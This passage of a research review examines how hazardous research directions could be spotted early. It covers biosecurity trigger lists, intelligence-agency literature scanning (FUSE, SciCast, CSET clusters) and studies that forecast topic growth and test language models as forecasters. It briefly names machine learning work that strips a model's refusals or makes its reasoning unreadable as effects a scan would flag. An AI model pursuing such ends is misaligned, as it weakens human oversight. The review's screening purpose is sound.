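Only H5N1 matches both lists, and the government wrote that policy during the H5N1 dispute, so the match is unsurprising.

### Do lists miss new dangers and hold up harmless work?

Critics say that trigger lists miss dangerous experiments and also flag harmless ones. Mousepox and mirror bacteria support the first complaint. The 2026 US policy tries to address it by replacing the list of agents with criteria based on consequences, but this seems to flag more harmless work.

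In 2025, NIH paused 40 projects under the executive order. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly, is treatable, and was not among the 15 agents listed in 2012. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Undark gives an example of useful work that a broad definition would catch. If a virus jumped to a new species, scientists might want to test whether it could grow in the cells of other animals. Adapting the virus to those cells would extend its host range, which would make the test a gain-of-function experiment of concern.

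ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, says he would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than prohibit the research. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, is uneasy. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he says the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

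A list of agents is narrow, but anyone can check a proposal against it in a minute. A test of consequences can cover organisms nobody has thought of, but it requires judgement, and scientists who could lose five years of funding will probably judge cautiously.

Defenders of lists can reply that a trigger only selects projects for a second look, so how much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Suppose a list flags 50 proposals out of 1,000, and only 2 of the 50 are dangerous, a precision of 4%. If each flag leads to an hour with a safety adviser, the 48 false alarms take 48 hours. If each flag suspends a project for a year, they hold up 48 project-years of research. A broad list is practical only under the first system. NIH seems to accept some of this reasoning. Its draft biosafety policy of August 2026, set out in *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend oversight to all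 biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

I find no equally good reply to the complaint about new dangers.

A list contains only what somebody has already thought of, so people have to keep adding to it. Horizon scans are one way to learn what to add, and mirror life went from a warning to a US funding ban this way. But the 2026 policy requires a review of its text only every four years, which would be far too slow for machine learning.

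### What carries over to machine learning

A list of effects would carry over fairly well to machine learning. It might include removing the refusals from a model that anyone can download, or making a model's reasoning unreadable. Researchers could check their plans against 15 questions about such effects in a few minutes, as users of the Quickscan do.

A list of agents would be much harder to write for machine learning. Biologists know from past outbreaks which pathogens kill people, but machine learning has no agreed equivalent, and a list of dangerous models would go out of date within months. Biosecurity bodies haven't solved this for computational work in their own field either. The United States Government policy does not prohibit purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, and it sets up a group to monitor the overlap with AI. NTI refers funders to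 other guidelines for such projects until it finishes its own.

The H5N1 case suggests that the best time for review is before funding, when nobody has the result yet. Early review works in biology because universities depend on government grants. But the US ban does not yet cover privately funded research, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules for ordering DNA. The gap would be much bigger in machine learning, because companies pay for much of the most advanced research themselves. A public funder could screen academic proposals, but it would have no grant to withhold from those companies.

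Review at publication would be even less useful in machine learning than it was for H5N1. *Science* and *Nature* held the H5N1 papers for months while officials argued. Machine learning papers are usually public as preprints before an editor could hold them, often with the code. A preprint server could run screening software on new submissions, but the researchers would already have their results and might have shared them.

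Machine learning experiments are also much cheaper to repeat. Repeating the H5N1 work would require a high-security laboratory, ferrets and trained staff. Many machine learning experiments need only rented computers and a few days, so stopping one team may delay a method very little. The largest training runs are an exception. Few companies can afford them, and staff plan them well in advance, so a review beforehand would be practical if the companies agreed or a law required it.

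The rule about surprises may be the easiest to copy. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so they are in the mousepox team's position more often than Fouchier and Kawaoka's. A laboratory could require anyone who finds an unexpected and dangerous ability to pause the work and tell a named person before posting anything. Unlike NTI's guidance, the rule should cover every project, including those that looked harmless at the start.

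## How do defence and intelligence agencies watch new research?

Defence and intelligence agencies watch research mainly to avoid being surprised by another country's technology and to get useful technology first, whereas biosecurity scans aim to keep research from causing harm. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says it wants its latest technology outlook both to reduce technological surprise and to create it.

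These aims can lead an agency to do the opposite of what people scanning for hazards would recommend. Suppose a paper describes software agents that find flaws in the computers controlling a power grid. People scanning for hazards might ask the researchers to warn grid operators before releasing any code. A defence agency might do that too, or it might hire the researchers. Osinga, Soldaat and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *TNO Technology Assessment Framework*, written for the Dutch research institute TNO, that whether a technology counts as a threat or an opportunity depends on whether one pictures the enemy or one's own side using it.

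Agencies that fear surprise look for research that will become important and work out later whether it is dangerous. Most of their tools therefore measure growth and influence, and would probably rank a harmless breakthrough in batteries above a small but hazardous research direction. The tools are still worth studying because some are meant to cover papers that nobody on an expert panel has read.

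### FUSE: software that reads the literature

The most ambitious public attempt to watch new research was FUSE, a programme from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Murdick (2010) presented it to possible contractors in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*. Analysts at the time needed months to assess one technical area. Murdick wanted software that could process a month of new papers and patents and assess every technical area worldwide within 24 hours.

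There was plenty to read. Murdick counted about 55 million publications and 6 million patents in English, and about 650,000 publications and 2 million patents in Chinese. The plan had five steps:

1. Software picks out the methods, equipment, people, funders and results in the full text of each document.
2. It connects these across related documents, for example by counting the groups that use a method.
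3. It follows the counts over time and marks turning points, such as the year when growth sped up or levelled off.
4. A statistical model converts these patterns into scores for "technical emergence".
5. The areas with the highest scores go to the top of a queue, and an analyst checks the evidence.

A technical area meant a set of at least about 100 related documents, much like a large research direction. A hazardous direction with 20 papers would have been too small to count as one.

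Murdick's own example, genetic algorithms, shows how late some signs can appear. These programs solve problems by mutating and recombining possible solutions. The first papers on evolution-inspired programs appeared in the 1950s and 1960s and got little follow-up. An influential book came out in 1975, and the first international conference took place in 1985. Software can easily detect a new conference, but this one came more than 20 years after John Holland introduced some of the key ideas in 1962.

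IARPA hired teams led by BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN and SRI International. *A Reasoning-based Framework for the Computation of Technical Emergence* (Alexander, 2013) describes SRI's system, Copernicus, which treated emergence as the phase in which a community of experts takes up a concept and develops it until people can understand or do something substantially new. The table applies four of Copernicus's indicators to the earlier example of models that reason in strings of numbers.

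| Indicator | What the software looks for | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Community growth | Researchers taking up the concept quickly | Twenty new groups publish on it in a year |
| Core community | A stable set of central works and authors | Most of the papers cite the same three |
| Topic proliferation | Separate camps within the concept | Some groups study speed and others accuracy |
| Application emergence | Use on several different problems | The method moves from puzzles to programming |

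None of these indicators measures harm, and they don't separate emerging concepts from others very sharply. Alexander tested one indicator on concepts whose history was already known. Of those that had not emerged, 46% scored 2.2 or lower, compared with 15% of those that had. If an agency flagged everything above 2.2 in a set of 1,000 concepts, of which 10 were emerging, it would catch eight or nine of the 10 and raise about 535 false alarms. Copernicus combined several indicators for this reason.

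Along with a score, Copernicus showed analysts a short explanation, then the theoretical reasons for the score, then the evidence behind those reasons. An analyst who doubted that a field was growing could check the evidence.

BAE's system, ARBITER, has the clearest published results. In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues tested whether it could use patents up to a given year to predict which technical terms would become much more common three years later. The team had developed more than 200 indicators. Some were counts of the inventors and organisations using a term. Others were based on the wording around it, because "we used X for" suggests a more mature technology than a sentence contrasting X with older methods.

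For English-language patents, precision and recall were both about 50%. For Chinese patents, recall was 47% and precision was 61%. The team thinks precision was higher probably because a larger share of the terms in Chinese patents took off, so the difference may be due more to the base rate than to the software.

The best predictor was past momentum, meaning that terms already spreading tended to keep spreading. This may help an investor, but a weak signal has no momentum yet. With data up to 2007, ARBITER gave quantum computing a score of zero because the term had rarely appeared in patents. That may have been the right forecast for patents in 2010, but an intelligence agency would have been unwise to ignore quantum computing because of it. One indicator did pick out quantum computing, which had more inventors describing it as an invention than any of the other nine computing terms in the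 example.

IARPA's goals narrowed as the work went on. Its *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* describes software that would nominate groups of related documents in English and at least two other languages. A later description, *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, says the software nominates technical terms, in English and Chinese only. Babko-Malaya and colleagues explain that they worked with single terms because they had trouble producing reliable training data for whole technologies. A scan for hazardous research directions would have the same problem, because there is no agreed list of past hazardous directions.

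IARPA planned for FUSE to end in early 2016, and IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* later listed it as past research. According to Wikipedia's *Meta (academic company)*, a Canadian start-up called Meta, which then had no connection to Facebook, turned SRI's FUSE research into a commercial product. Fortune (2017) reported that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, was buying Meta and would offer its tools free to all researchers. The service closed in 2022. Other FUSE researchers published a script, described in *An indicator of technical emergence*, that calculates emergence indicators for a topic. The user has to choose the topic, so the script suits issue-centred scanning better than exploratory scanning.

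### ForeST: asking people to bet

IARPA's next programme, ForeST, relied more on human judgement. Its public forecasting tournament, SciCast, was a prediction market that opened in January 2014. The current price served as the group's estimate. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) gives the example of a question about whether Amazon would deliver packages commercially by drone before the end of 2017. The market put the chance at slightly over 50%.

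SciCast was also combinatorial, so people could bet on how one answer depended on another. Suppose the market thinks there is a 40% chance that a cheap new training method will work on large models. If it works, the chance that a major company uses it within two years is 70%, and otherwise it is 20%. The overall chance of adoption is then:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

If a paper shows that the method works, the forecast for adoption rises from 40% to 70% without anyone placing another bet. This would be useful for forecasting hazardous research directions, where one early result can change the likelihood of several later ones.

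IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* reports more than 10,000 participants, more than 700 questions and accuracy up to 40% better than its benchmarks. The 40% figure is the best case, so the typical improvement was presumably smaller. The market also needed people to write its questions. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology*, ForeST sought ways to generate questions from indicators in papers and patents, which would have combined FUSE's broad scanning of the literature with the crowd's judgement. But SciCast lost its main IARPA funding and was on hiatus by January 2016, almost two years before the answer to the Amazon question was due.

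### CSET's maps of research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, still combines software and experts, and does so publicly. It sorts more than 259 million publications into nearly 87,000 clusters by which papers cite each other. Citations can connect papers even when their authors use different names for the same idea, so a searcher doesn't need to know the right keyword.

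Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, used these clusters to look for AI research that might matter to the US Department of Defense. They began with papers by the department's researchers, which appeared in 34,387 clusters. They kept the clusters where those papers were central or highly cited and where papers from elsewhere were citing them. From these, they selected clusters that influenced other clusters and had at least half their papers on AI. The 17 that remained had all grown quickly for their size and age.

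Six experts received the list a week before a workshop. One cluster, on forging images and detecting forgeries, surprised them, and they thought it might matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. They also noticed that eight clusters concerned robots and navigation, which together could have a large effect on military drones. The experts with the widest personal networks found the list less useful, perhaps because they had already heard about more of the research.

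But the list contained nothing on large language models, two years after ChatGPT made them famous. Probasco and Schoeberl point out that papers lag behind discoveries. Their selection criteria also excluded work on these models. CSET redraws its clusters only every two years, so a very new direction may go unnoticed inside an older cluster. Chinese-language research is also under-represented because of restrictions on using Chinese databases.

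The experts noticed that language models were missing, so each half of the method found something the other did not. But they could notice this only because language models were already well known.

### Watching with experts

Other defence bodies rely more heavily on experts. The Australian outlook appears every two years and looks five to 20 years ahead. Its analysts look for emerging technologies and ask where each might lead. They also work backwards from the military's needs to technologies that could meet them.

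Suppose analysts notice research on small drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps. They next consider how it might combine with other technologies. With cheap batteries and onboard AI, it could produce swarms that keep flying when someone jams their satellite navigation. The analysts then interview and survey specialists in government, industry and universities about how soon this might happen.

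After that, experts and military staff work through a shared scenario, such as an attack on an air base. They ask how the technology would change operations, whether it fits current strategy, and what new risks or opportunities it creates. The findings go into a guide for defence leaders, with projected timelines and levels of readiness. The process turns a technical finding, such as "drones can navigate by camera", into something a commander can act on, such as "this base may need a defence that does not depend on jamming". A warning about machine learning would need the same translation, because a minister can do little with a report that models have begun to reason in numbers.

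The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* is much broader. It describes six trends, including a "biotechnology revolution" and a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology, and gives respondents' ratings of each trend's impact on NATO and time to mature. One of its main judgements is that recruiting, training and retaining talent will be a key battleground. The report may help senior leaders set priorities, but the bioengineering panels would have rejected most of its trends as too broad, and nobody could use them to decide which machine learning papers to read.

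TNO's framework helps analysts avoid such vagueness. They first decide whether to assess a whole field, such as quantum technology, or one application, such as quantum radar. They also choose a period and a range of technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a working system in use). Then they judge the technology's impact and how likely someone is to use it.

The criteria for likelihood include cost, ease of use, wide availability and how hard it is to trace the user. They would apply well to AI misuse. A free tool that removes a model's refusals, for example, would score as likely to be misused on all four. The criteria work less well for research that makes AI systems harder to oversee, because that harm can occur without anyone choosing a weapon.

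### How accurate were the forecasts?

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report an encouraging record for past forecasts. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world.

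A forecast counted as right if the system had reached readiness level 8, meaning that it had been built and had passed its tests, or if it was on sale or in experimental use. The judges could give partial credit, and most gave half marks to the forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

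The average score was 0.76. The panel of authors was right 81% of the time if every forecast with at least half marks counts as a success, and 89% of the time if a forecast only had to point to a promising area of research. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while forecasts about physical things, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

Other studies found much lower accuracy. Kott and Perconti cite Fye and colleagues, who in 2013 found that only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the gap may come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a technology forecast in 2000 for 2020 had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti's rule accepted any arrival by 2020, even one in 2003. The looser rule suits a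 general who wants to know what an enemy might have, but it is less suitable for measuring lead time because a forecast that is 17 years off can still get the full score.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations, made in 1967 | Up to 33 | Panel judged them good and timely | Under 50% |
| Army's STAR21 study, 1992 | About 15, some 30 | Letter grades from Army scientists | About a C |
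| Fye and colleagues' collection | 11 or more | Close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti's collection | 20–30 | Ready by 2020 | 76% |

Some of Kott and Perconti's choices probably raised the score. They left out forecasts that were too vague to check, such as the "growing role of information", so the 76% applies only to the clearer ones. Leaving out the vague forecasts was reasonable, and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense that also warned against forecasts without dates or testable events. The forecasts they kept varied in difficulty, and some contradicted each other. One forecast was that electromagnetic guns would operate on an aerial gunship, and another was that they would not be available on any ground or air platform. Without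 a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much skill it took to score 76%.

An article on the website War on the Rocks nevertheless says that long-term military predictions are correct "about 70-80 percent of the time". That is too confident, given the results in the table.

Kott and Perconti also didn't count the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. They call this perhaps a far more profound limitation. Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21*, looked for such misses. They asked senior Army scientists to grade a 1992 study's predictions on 104 topics as about right, too cautious, too optimistic, wrong, or missing something important. Very few were graded too cautious, and the other grades were spread about evenly, so perhaps only a quarter were about right. The most serious miss was the World Wide Web.

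That miss makes the high scores for information technology less reassuring for machine learning. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright likewise found that the 1967 forecasts did best on computers and communications, at about 80%. Albright explained that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Extending trends might also work for the cost of running a model, but it would not have predicted the Web, and it probably wouldn't predict a new training method that makes models harder to oversee.

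### What the analysts wanted

IARPA also asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, to find out what government users needed. The resulting report, *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016), draws on interviews with staff at 11 agencies and offices, including the CIA and the National Institutes of Health. Many distrusted automated tools and wanted an analyst to interpret any output before it reached a decision-maker.

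They also needed more help following current technologies than predicting future ones. The volume of information overwhelmed them, and some technologies developed faster than they could follow. They asked for summaries of new work, alerts when an indicator crossed a set level, and ways to follow a technology when its name changed or to identify the key people in a field. Some wanted an estimate of how likely a technology was to have both civilian and military uses.

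These requests are more modest than FUSE's original goal and would suit a machine learning scan. A weekly summary that groups 30 related papers under one heading doesn't need to predict anything. It would let a specialist notice that a direction exists, which expert panels find the hardest step.

### What classification hides

Outsiders can't tell whether FUSE ever helped anyone avoid a surprise. Trajectory Magazine's *Success and Failure* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that most of IARPA's unclassified programmes become classified when intelligence agencies take them over. The public record would therefore look much the same whether analysts use a successor to FUSE every day or abandoned FUSE in 2016.

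Secrecy affects the accuracy studies too. Kott and Perconti left out forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and about any technology too sensitive to assess from open sources. Their judges also had to ignore anything they knew only from their work. Kott and Perconti think this made little difference, because most 20-year forecasts are published openly. That may be true, but the secret technologies could include the ones most likely to surprise an enemy, and outsiders can't check whether forecasters did better or worse on those.

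A secret scan also loses contributors. A National Academies committee that studied forecasting for the US government thought an unclassified system was crucial for getting people around the world to take part. Machine learning researchers work in many countries, and one country's intelligence service would struggle to get candid answers from researchers in the others. The scan's warnings might also never reach the researchers whose work prompted them.

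## Can the rise of a research topic be predicted?

Researchers outside the intelligence agencies have publicly tested forecasts of topic growth, including some for machine learning. If the forecasts work, people running a scan could estimate whether a research direction with 20 papers will soon have 200, and have experts judge its dangers while it is still small.

### How software turns papers into topics

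Papers do not come with agreed topic labels, so software has to work the topics out from the words or the citations.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) studied the keywords of 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. A program called KeyBERT turned each paper's text, and each phrase in it, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. It then chose the phrases whose numbers were closest to those of the whole text as the paper's keywords. Khanbayov and Kurban merged different wordings of the same idea and counted how many papers had each keyword in each year.

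Merging keyword variants changes the counts a lot. In 2025, about 1,296 papers had the label "large language models", but 3,720 had a keyword containing "language model". Without merging, undercounting is worst for new topics because nobody has settled on a name. In the 2025 data, research on AI agents appears under "agent", "agents", "LLM agents" and "multi-agent system". A hazardous direction with 12 papers could look like four unrelated topics with three papers each.

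In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) sorted 43 million papers into about 105,000 citation clusters. Like CSET's clusters, these don't depend on names. But a new paper joins the cluster that its references point to, so the first papers in a new direction may be scattered among older clusters.

### Four warning signs

Khanbayov and Kurban found that some AI topics grow steadily and others suddenly. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, grew steadily from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. Papers on language models stayed below 340 a year through 2022, then reached 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

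To spot such jumps in advance, Khanbayov and Kurban flagged a topic if it met all four of these criteria:

- **Recency:** it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- **Acceleration:** its yearly count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- **Spread:** it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- **Scale:** it had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

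Suppose the conferences accept 4 papers on models that reason in strings of numbers one year and 12 the next, spread over three conferences. The topic is flagged because it is new, its paper count has tripled, and it is neither too small nor too large.

Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. A topic "exploded" if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as it had in 2022.

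| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 topics that met the criteria, 19 exploded, a precision of 27%. Thirty topics exploded in all, so recall was 63%. Since 13.5% of all the topics exploded, picking 71 at random would have found about 10 of the 30, or about half as many as the criteria did.

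Some of the false alarms were nearly correct. Federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without pooling their data, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count. The misses are more worrying. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, grew 4.4-fold but failed the recency test because it appeared in the data before 2020. A scan for hazards that used the same test would miss an old idea that became dangerous when computers got faster.

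The rule for an explosion is also easier to meet than it sounds. It counts papers, so it depends on the growth of the whole field, although Khanbayov and Kurban say it doesn't. The five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that only kept pace with the field would have more than doubled. To triple by 2025, it needed to raise its share of all papers by about a third.

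The test wasn't completely blind either, because Khanbayov and Kurban chose the criteria after studying five famous cases, including language models and diffusion models, which took off during the test years. The thresholds came from earlier data, but knowing what had happened may have influenced which criteria they tried. Their list of topics to watch in 2026–2028 will be a fairer test.

### Scoring forecasts like storm warnings

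Precision and recall can pull in opposite directions, so forecasters often want a single score. Klavans and colleagues used the critical success index, which comes from weather forecasting:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

For Khanbayov and Kurban's test, this is 19 ÷ (19 + 52 + 11) = 19/82, or 23%.

That is just under the 25% threshold that Klavans and colleagues adopted from FUSE, the intelligence programme that Murdick had managed. The people running FUSE wanted a standard that analysts would understand, so they borrowed one from forecasts of major storms three days ahead. These forecasts are right about one time in three and miss about half the storms. For every 100 storms, forecasters predict 50, miss 50 and raise 100 false alarms. The score is the 50 correct predictions divided by the total of 200, or 25%.

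The index leaves out correct "no" forecasts, such as the 141 topics that were not flagged and did not take off, so a method can't score well by flagging nothing. But the index still depends on the base rate. Flagging all 223 of Khanbayov and Kurban's topics would score 13.5%. If only 3% of topics took off, the same strategy would score 3%, and reaching 25% would take much more skill.

Klavans and colleagues exceeded the threshold in six of nine broad fields of science and in 10 of 11 computing disciplines. They counted growth as exceptional if a cluster's share of all publications rose by at least 8% a year over three years, or 26% in total. Using shares corrects for the growth of the literature as a whole. They also measured growth from the cluster's earlier peak, so that a topic recovering from a bad year wouldn't count as a new one.

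Some of the indicators used in these forecasts are simple. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* defines *paper vitality* as the average of 1 ÷ (age + 1) over a cluster's papers. A cluster with two papers from this year, one from last year and one from three years ago scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 4, or 0.69. If all four papers were nine years old, the cluster would score 0.1. Another indicator is the number of papers in leading journals and conferences. The study applied the method to 55,975 clusters and forecast extreme growth for 3–4% of them. CSET uses such forecasts to identify the AI research it expects to be most active.

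The computing result is the best evidence that software can forecast growth in a field like machine learning, but some of the forecasts used clusters built partly from later citations, which nobody would have had at the time. Klavans and colleagues estimate that these citations would move less than 1% of papers a year from one cluster to another, but they did not measure the effect on the scores. A 26% gain in share is also modest, so a method could predict many such gains and still miss a rise as large as that of language models.

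*Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) includes 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters and identifies which clusters later grew. Other researchers can use this data to try to improve on the indicators.

### Sealing a forecast in advance

All these tests used years whose outcomes were already known. Klavans and colleagues also named ten communities that they expected to grow after 2018 and promised to score these predictions once 2021 data were available. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for the scores but did not find them. Gracia also found no company or public foresight programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists.

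Gracia proposes a protocol that would make such verdicts harder to avoid. The forecaster fixes four things before anyone can know the outcome:

1. **The date.** The forecast uses the literature as it stood on 30 June of a given year.
2. **The candidates.** The forecaster fixes the full set of topics to choose from, then picks exactly 20. Without a fixed length, the forecaster could keep adding topics until one succeeded.
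3. **The verdict rule.** A topic is fast-growing if, three years after the forecast year, it has at least 100 papers and at least three times as many as in the year before the forecast. It is a failure if its count has fallen by 30% or more.
4. **The comparison with chance.** The forecaster works out how many fast-growing topics a random draw of 20 from the same candidates would contain.

For a 2017 forecast, a topic that went from 40 papers in 2016 to 130 in 2020 would count as fast-growing. One that went from 10 to 60 would not, even though it grew six-fold, because it never reached 100 papers.

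The forecaster then computes a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and records proof of its date in the Bitcoin blockchain. The list can stay secret until the predictions are judged. This would suit a scan for hazards, because the team could later prove what it had predicted without having published a list of promising ways to cause harm.

Gracia tried the protocol on a detector for biomedical research, with 20 topics a year for 2017 to 2022, or 120 slots in all.

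| Method | Chosen from | Fast-growing | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | All tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics of the previous year | All tracked topics | 0 | 5 |
| Simple growth ratio | All tracked topics | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | All tracked topics | 45 | 10 |
| Random choice | The detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The detector | The detector's candidates | 85 | 3 |

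A perfect forecaster could have filled only 114 of the 120 slots with fast-growing topics, because some years had fewer than 20 among the candidates. The detector filled 85, which is very good if the result holds up.

There are strong reasons to be cautious about the detector's results. It is an unpublished product of Loxyn, a French company in which Gracia has a financial interest, and Gracia already knew these outcomes when developing it. Much of the improvement over chance comes from the selection of candidates, which is also secret. This selection raises the result of a random choice from 1.8 to 26.7, about 15-fold, and the detector's ranking then raises that about three-fold. Burst detection, a published method that looks for points when papers on a topic start to appear unusually often, found 45 fast-growing topics without the secret selection.

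Gracia acknowledges that a test on past data can easily go wrong. One revision of the detector used data up to 2025 while supposedly forecasting from 2021, so it appeared to predict the decline in papers on COVID-19. Without the later data, the revision did far worse than the version it was supposed to improve, but Gracia had already sealed a forecast made with it.

Six sealed forecasts now exist, but only two use exactly the program that scored 85. Their results are due in early 2029 and early 2030, and until then nobody will know how well the detector predicts.

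Even a good detector may not identify topics early. Gracia searched the grants of eight research funders for the 63 distinct fast-growing topics on the detector's lists. The US National Institutes of Health had funded work naming 56 of them before the detector first listed them, and for half of those the funding came at least 57 months earlier. The agency was early partly because it funds so much. Of all the candidate topics it had funded, 20.8% became fast-growing, hardly more than the 20.2% of candidates overall. For machine learning, this suggests that a scan should cover grant awards as well as papers, though grant awards would not cover companies' own research.

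### Reading abstracts instead of waiting for citations

Citations take years to build up. The disruption index, a well-known measure of whether a paper changed its field, measures how often later papers cite that paper instead of the work it built on. The usual version needs five years of citations. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, so the index could not measure its effect until 2022.

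Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, instead examined what abstracts assume. Before the Transformer, most language software used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. They used a cheap language model to classify whether each paper in a set of 23,567 abstracts relied on recurrence, argued against it, or reported problems with it. Their method raised an alarm when the share of papers in one of these categories stayed well above its earlier level for two quarters in a row.

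The alarm came in the first quarter of 2016, five quarters before the Transformer paper. It came 25 quarters before the disruption index could have registered that paper, but 20 of those quarters are the five years the index needs after a paper is published. When Ustyuzhanin and colleagues repeated the exercise for image recognition, the alarm came one quarter after AlexNet, the neural network that transformed that field.

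Even the five quarters of warning are doubtful. The alarm went off because the share of papers relying on recurrent networks had risen to a peak, while the share arguing against them never crossed its threshold. Someone watching in 2016 would have learned that recurrent networks were unusually popular, which gave little reason to expect them to disappear. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also chose both cases knowing how they ended.

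The technique may still be useful for hazards, because it tracks an old assumption and can be used without naming whatever replaces it. A scan could check every abstract for the assumption that a model reasons in words people can read. If the share of abstracts with that assumption fell, overseers would have a warning, whether the new methods used numbers, images or something else.

Using language models to label about 43,000 abstracts, slightly more than arXiv received in September 2026, cost less than $11. Error is a bigger problem than cost. The models matched human labels on 74% of 97 abstracts, and on 88% of those that were clearly on the subject. That is accurate enough to detect a topic's share of papers rising from 20% to 60%, but not to find a direction with 20 papers among 40,000, because mislabelled papers would far outnumber those 20.

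Software can also predict how much attention an uncited paper will get. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a model to predict a paper's citations over five years from its title, abstract and date. For papers from 2021, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A scan could use such scores to decide which papers in a new direction to read first, though a dangerous paper may get few citations.

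### What language models add

Language models are trained on far more papers than any expert has read, so one might expect them to forecast well. Researchers usually test this by limiting a model to information from before a certain date and comparing its answers with what happened next.

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) first tested simple methods of prediction. It sorted about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 into 202 topics and used the first year to predict how each topic's share would change in the second. Extending each topic's past trend gave a correlation of 0.52 between predicted and actual changes. Adding up the citations to each topic's papers gave a higher correlation, 0.61, but got the size of the changes badly wrong. That error may not matter much for triage, because a scan mainly needs to know which topics to look at first.

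In a harder test, Ajith and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the earlier papers that a real future paper had built on and asked it to write that paper's title and abstract. Its answers averaged 5.64 for similarity to the real paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. Submitting one of the earlier papers instead scored 4.31, and an agent that could also search the older literature scored 5.86. These gains are modest, and people running a real scan wouldn't know which earlier papers to start from.

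When Ajith and colleagues used language models to simulate a year of research, the invented papers were less varied than the real ones and became increasingly alike. A scan that used a language model to generate future directions would probably produce many versions of the obvious ones.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines. Given four possible ways to achieve an advance, GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. But when asked whether a stated advance would happen by a certain date, none of the six models scored above 53%, compared with 50% by guessing.

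Those yes-or-no questions were very specific. One asked whether a study would show that a type of drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without further affecting breathing or the heart. The matching false version changed the result. A scan needs broader forecasts, such as whether a line of research will succeed at all, and models could be better at those than the scores suggest.

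The models also predicted dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for the older GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues see this as a systematic error, but some of it may come from the benchmark's design, because it contains only advances published by March 2026. For example, a model might correctly assign an advance an even chance of coming in 2025 or 2029. The benchmark would include that advance only if it came in 2025, so the model's average guess would look late.

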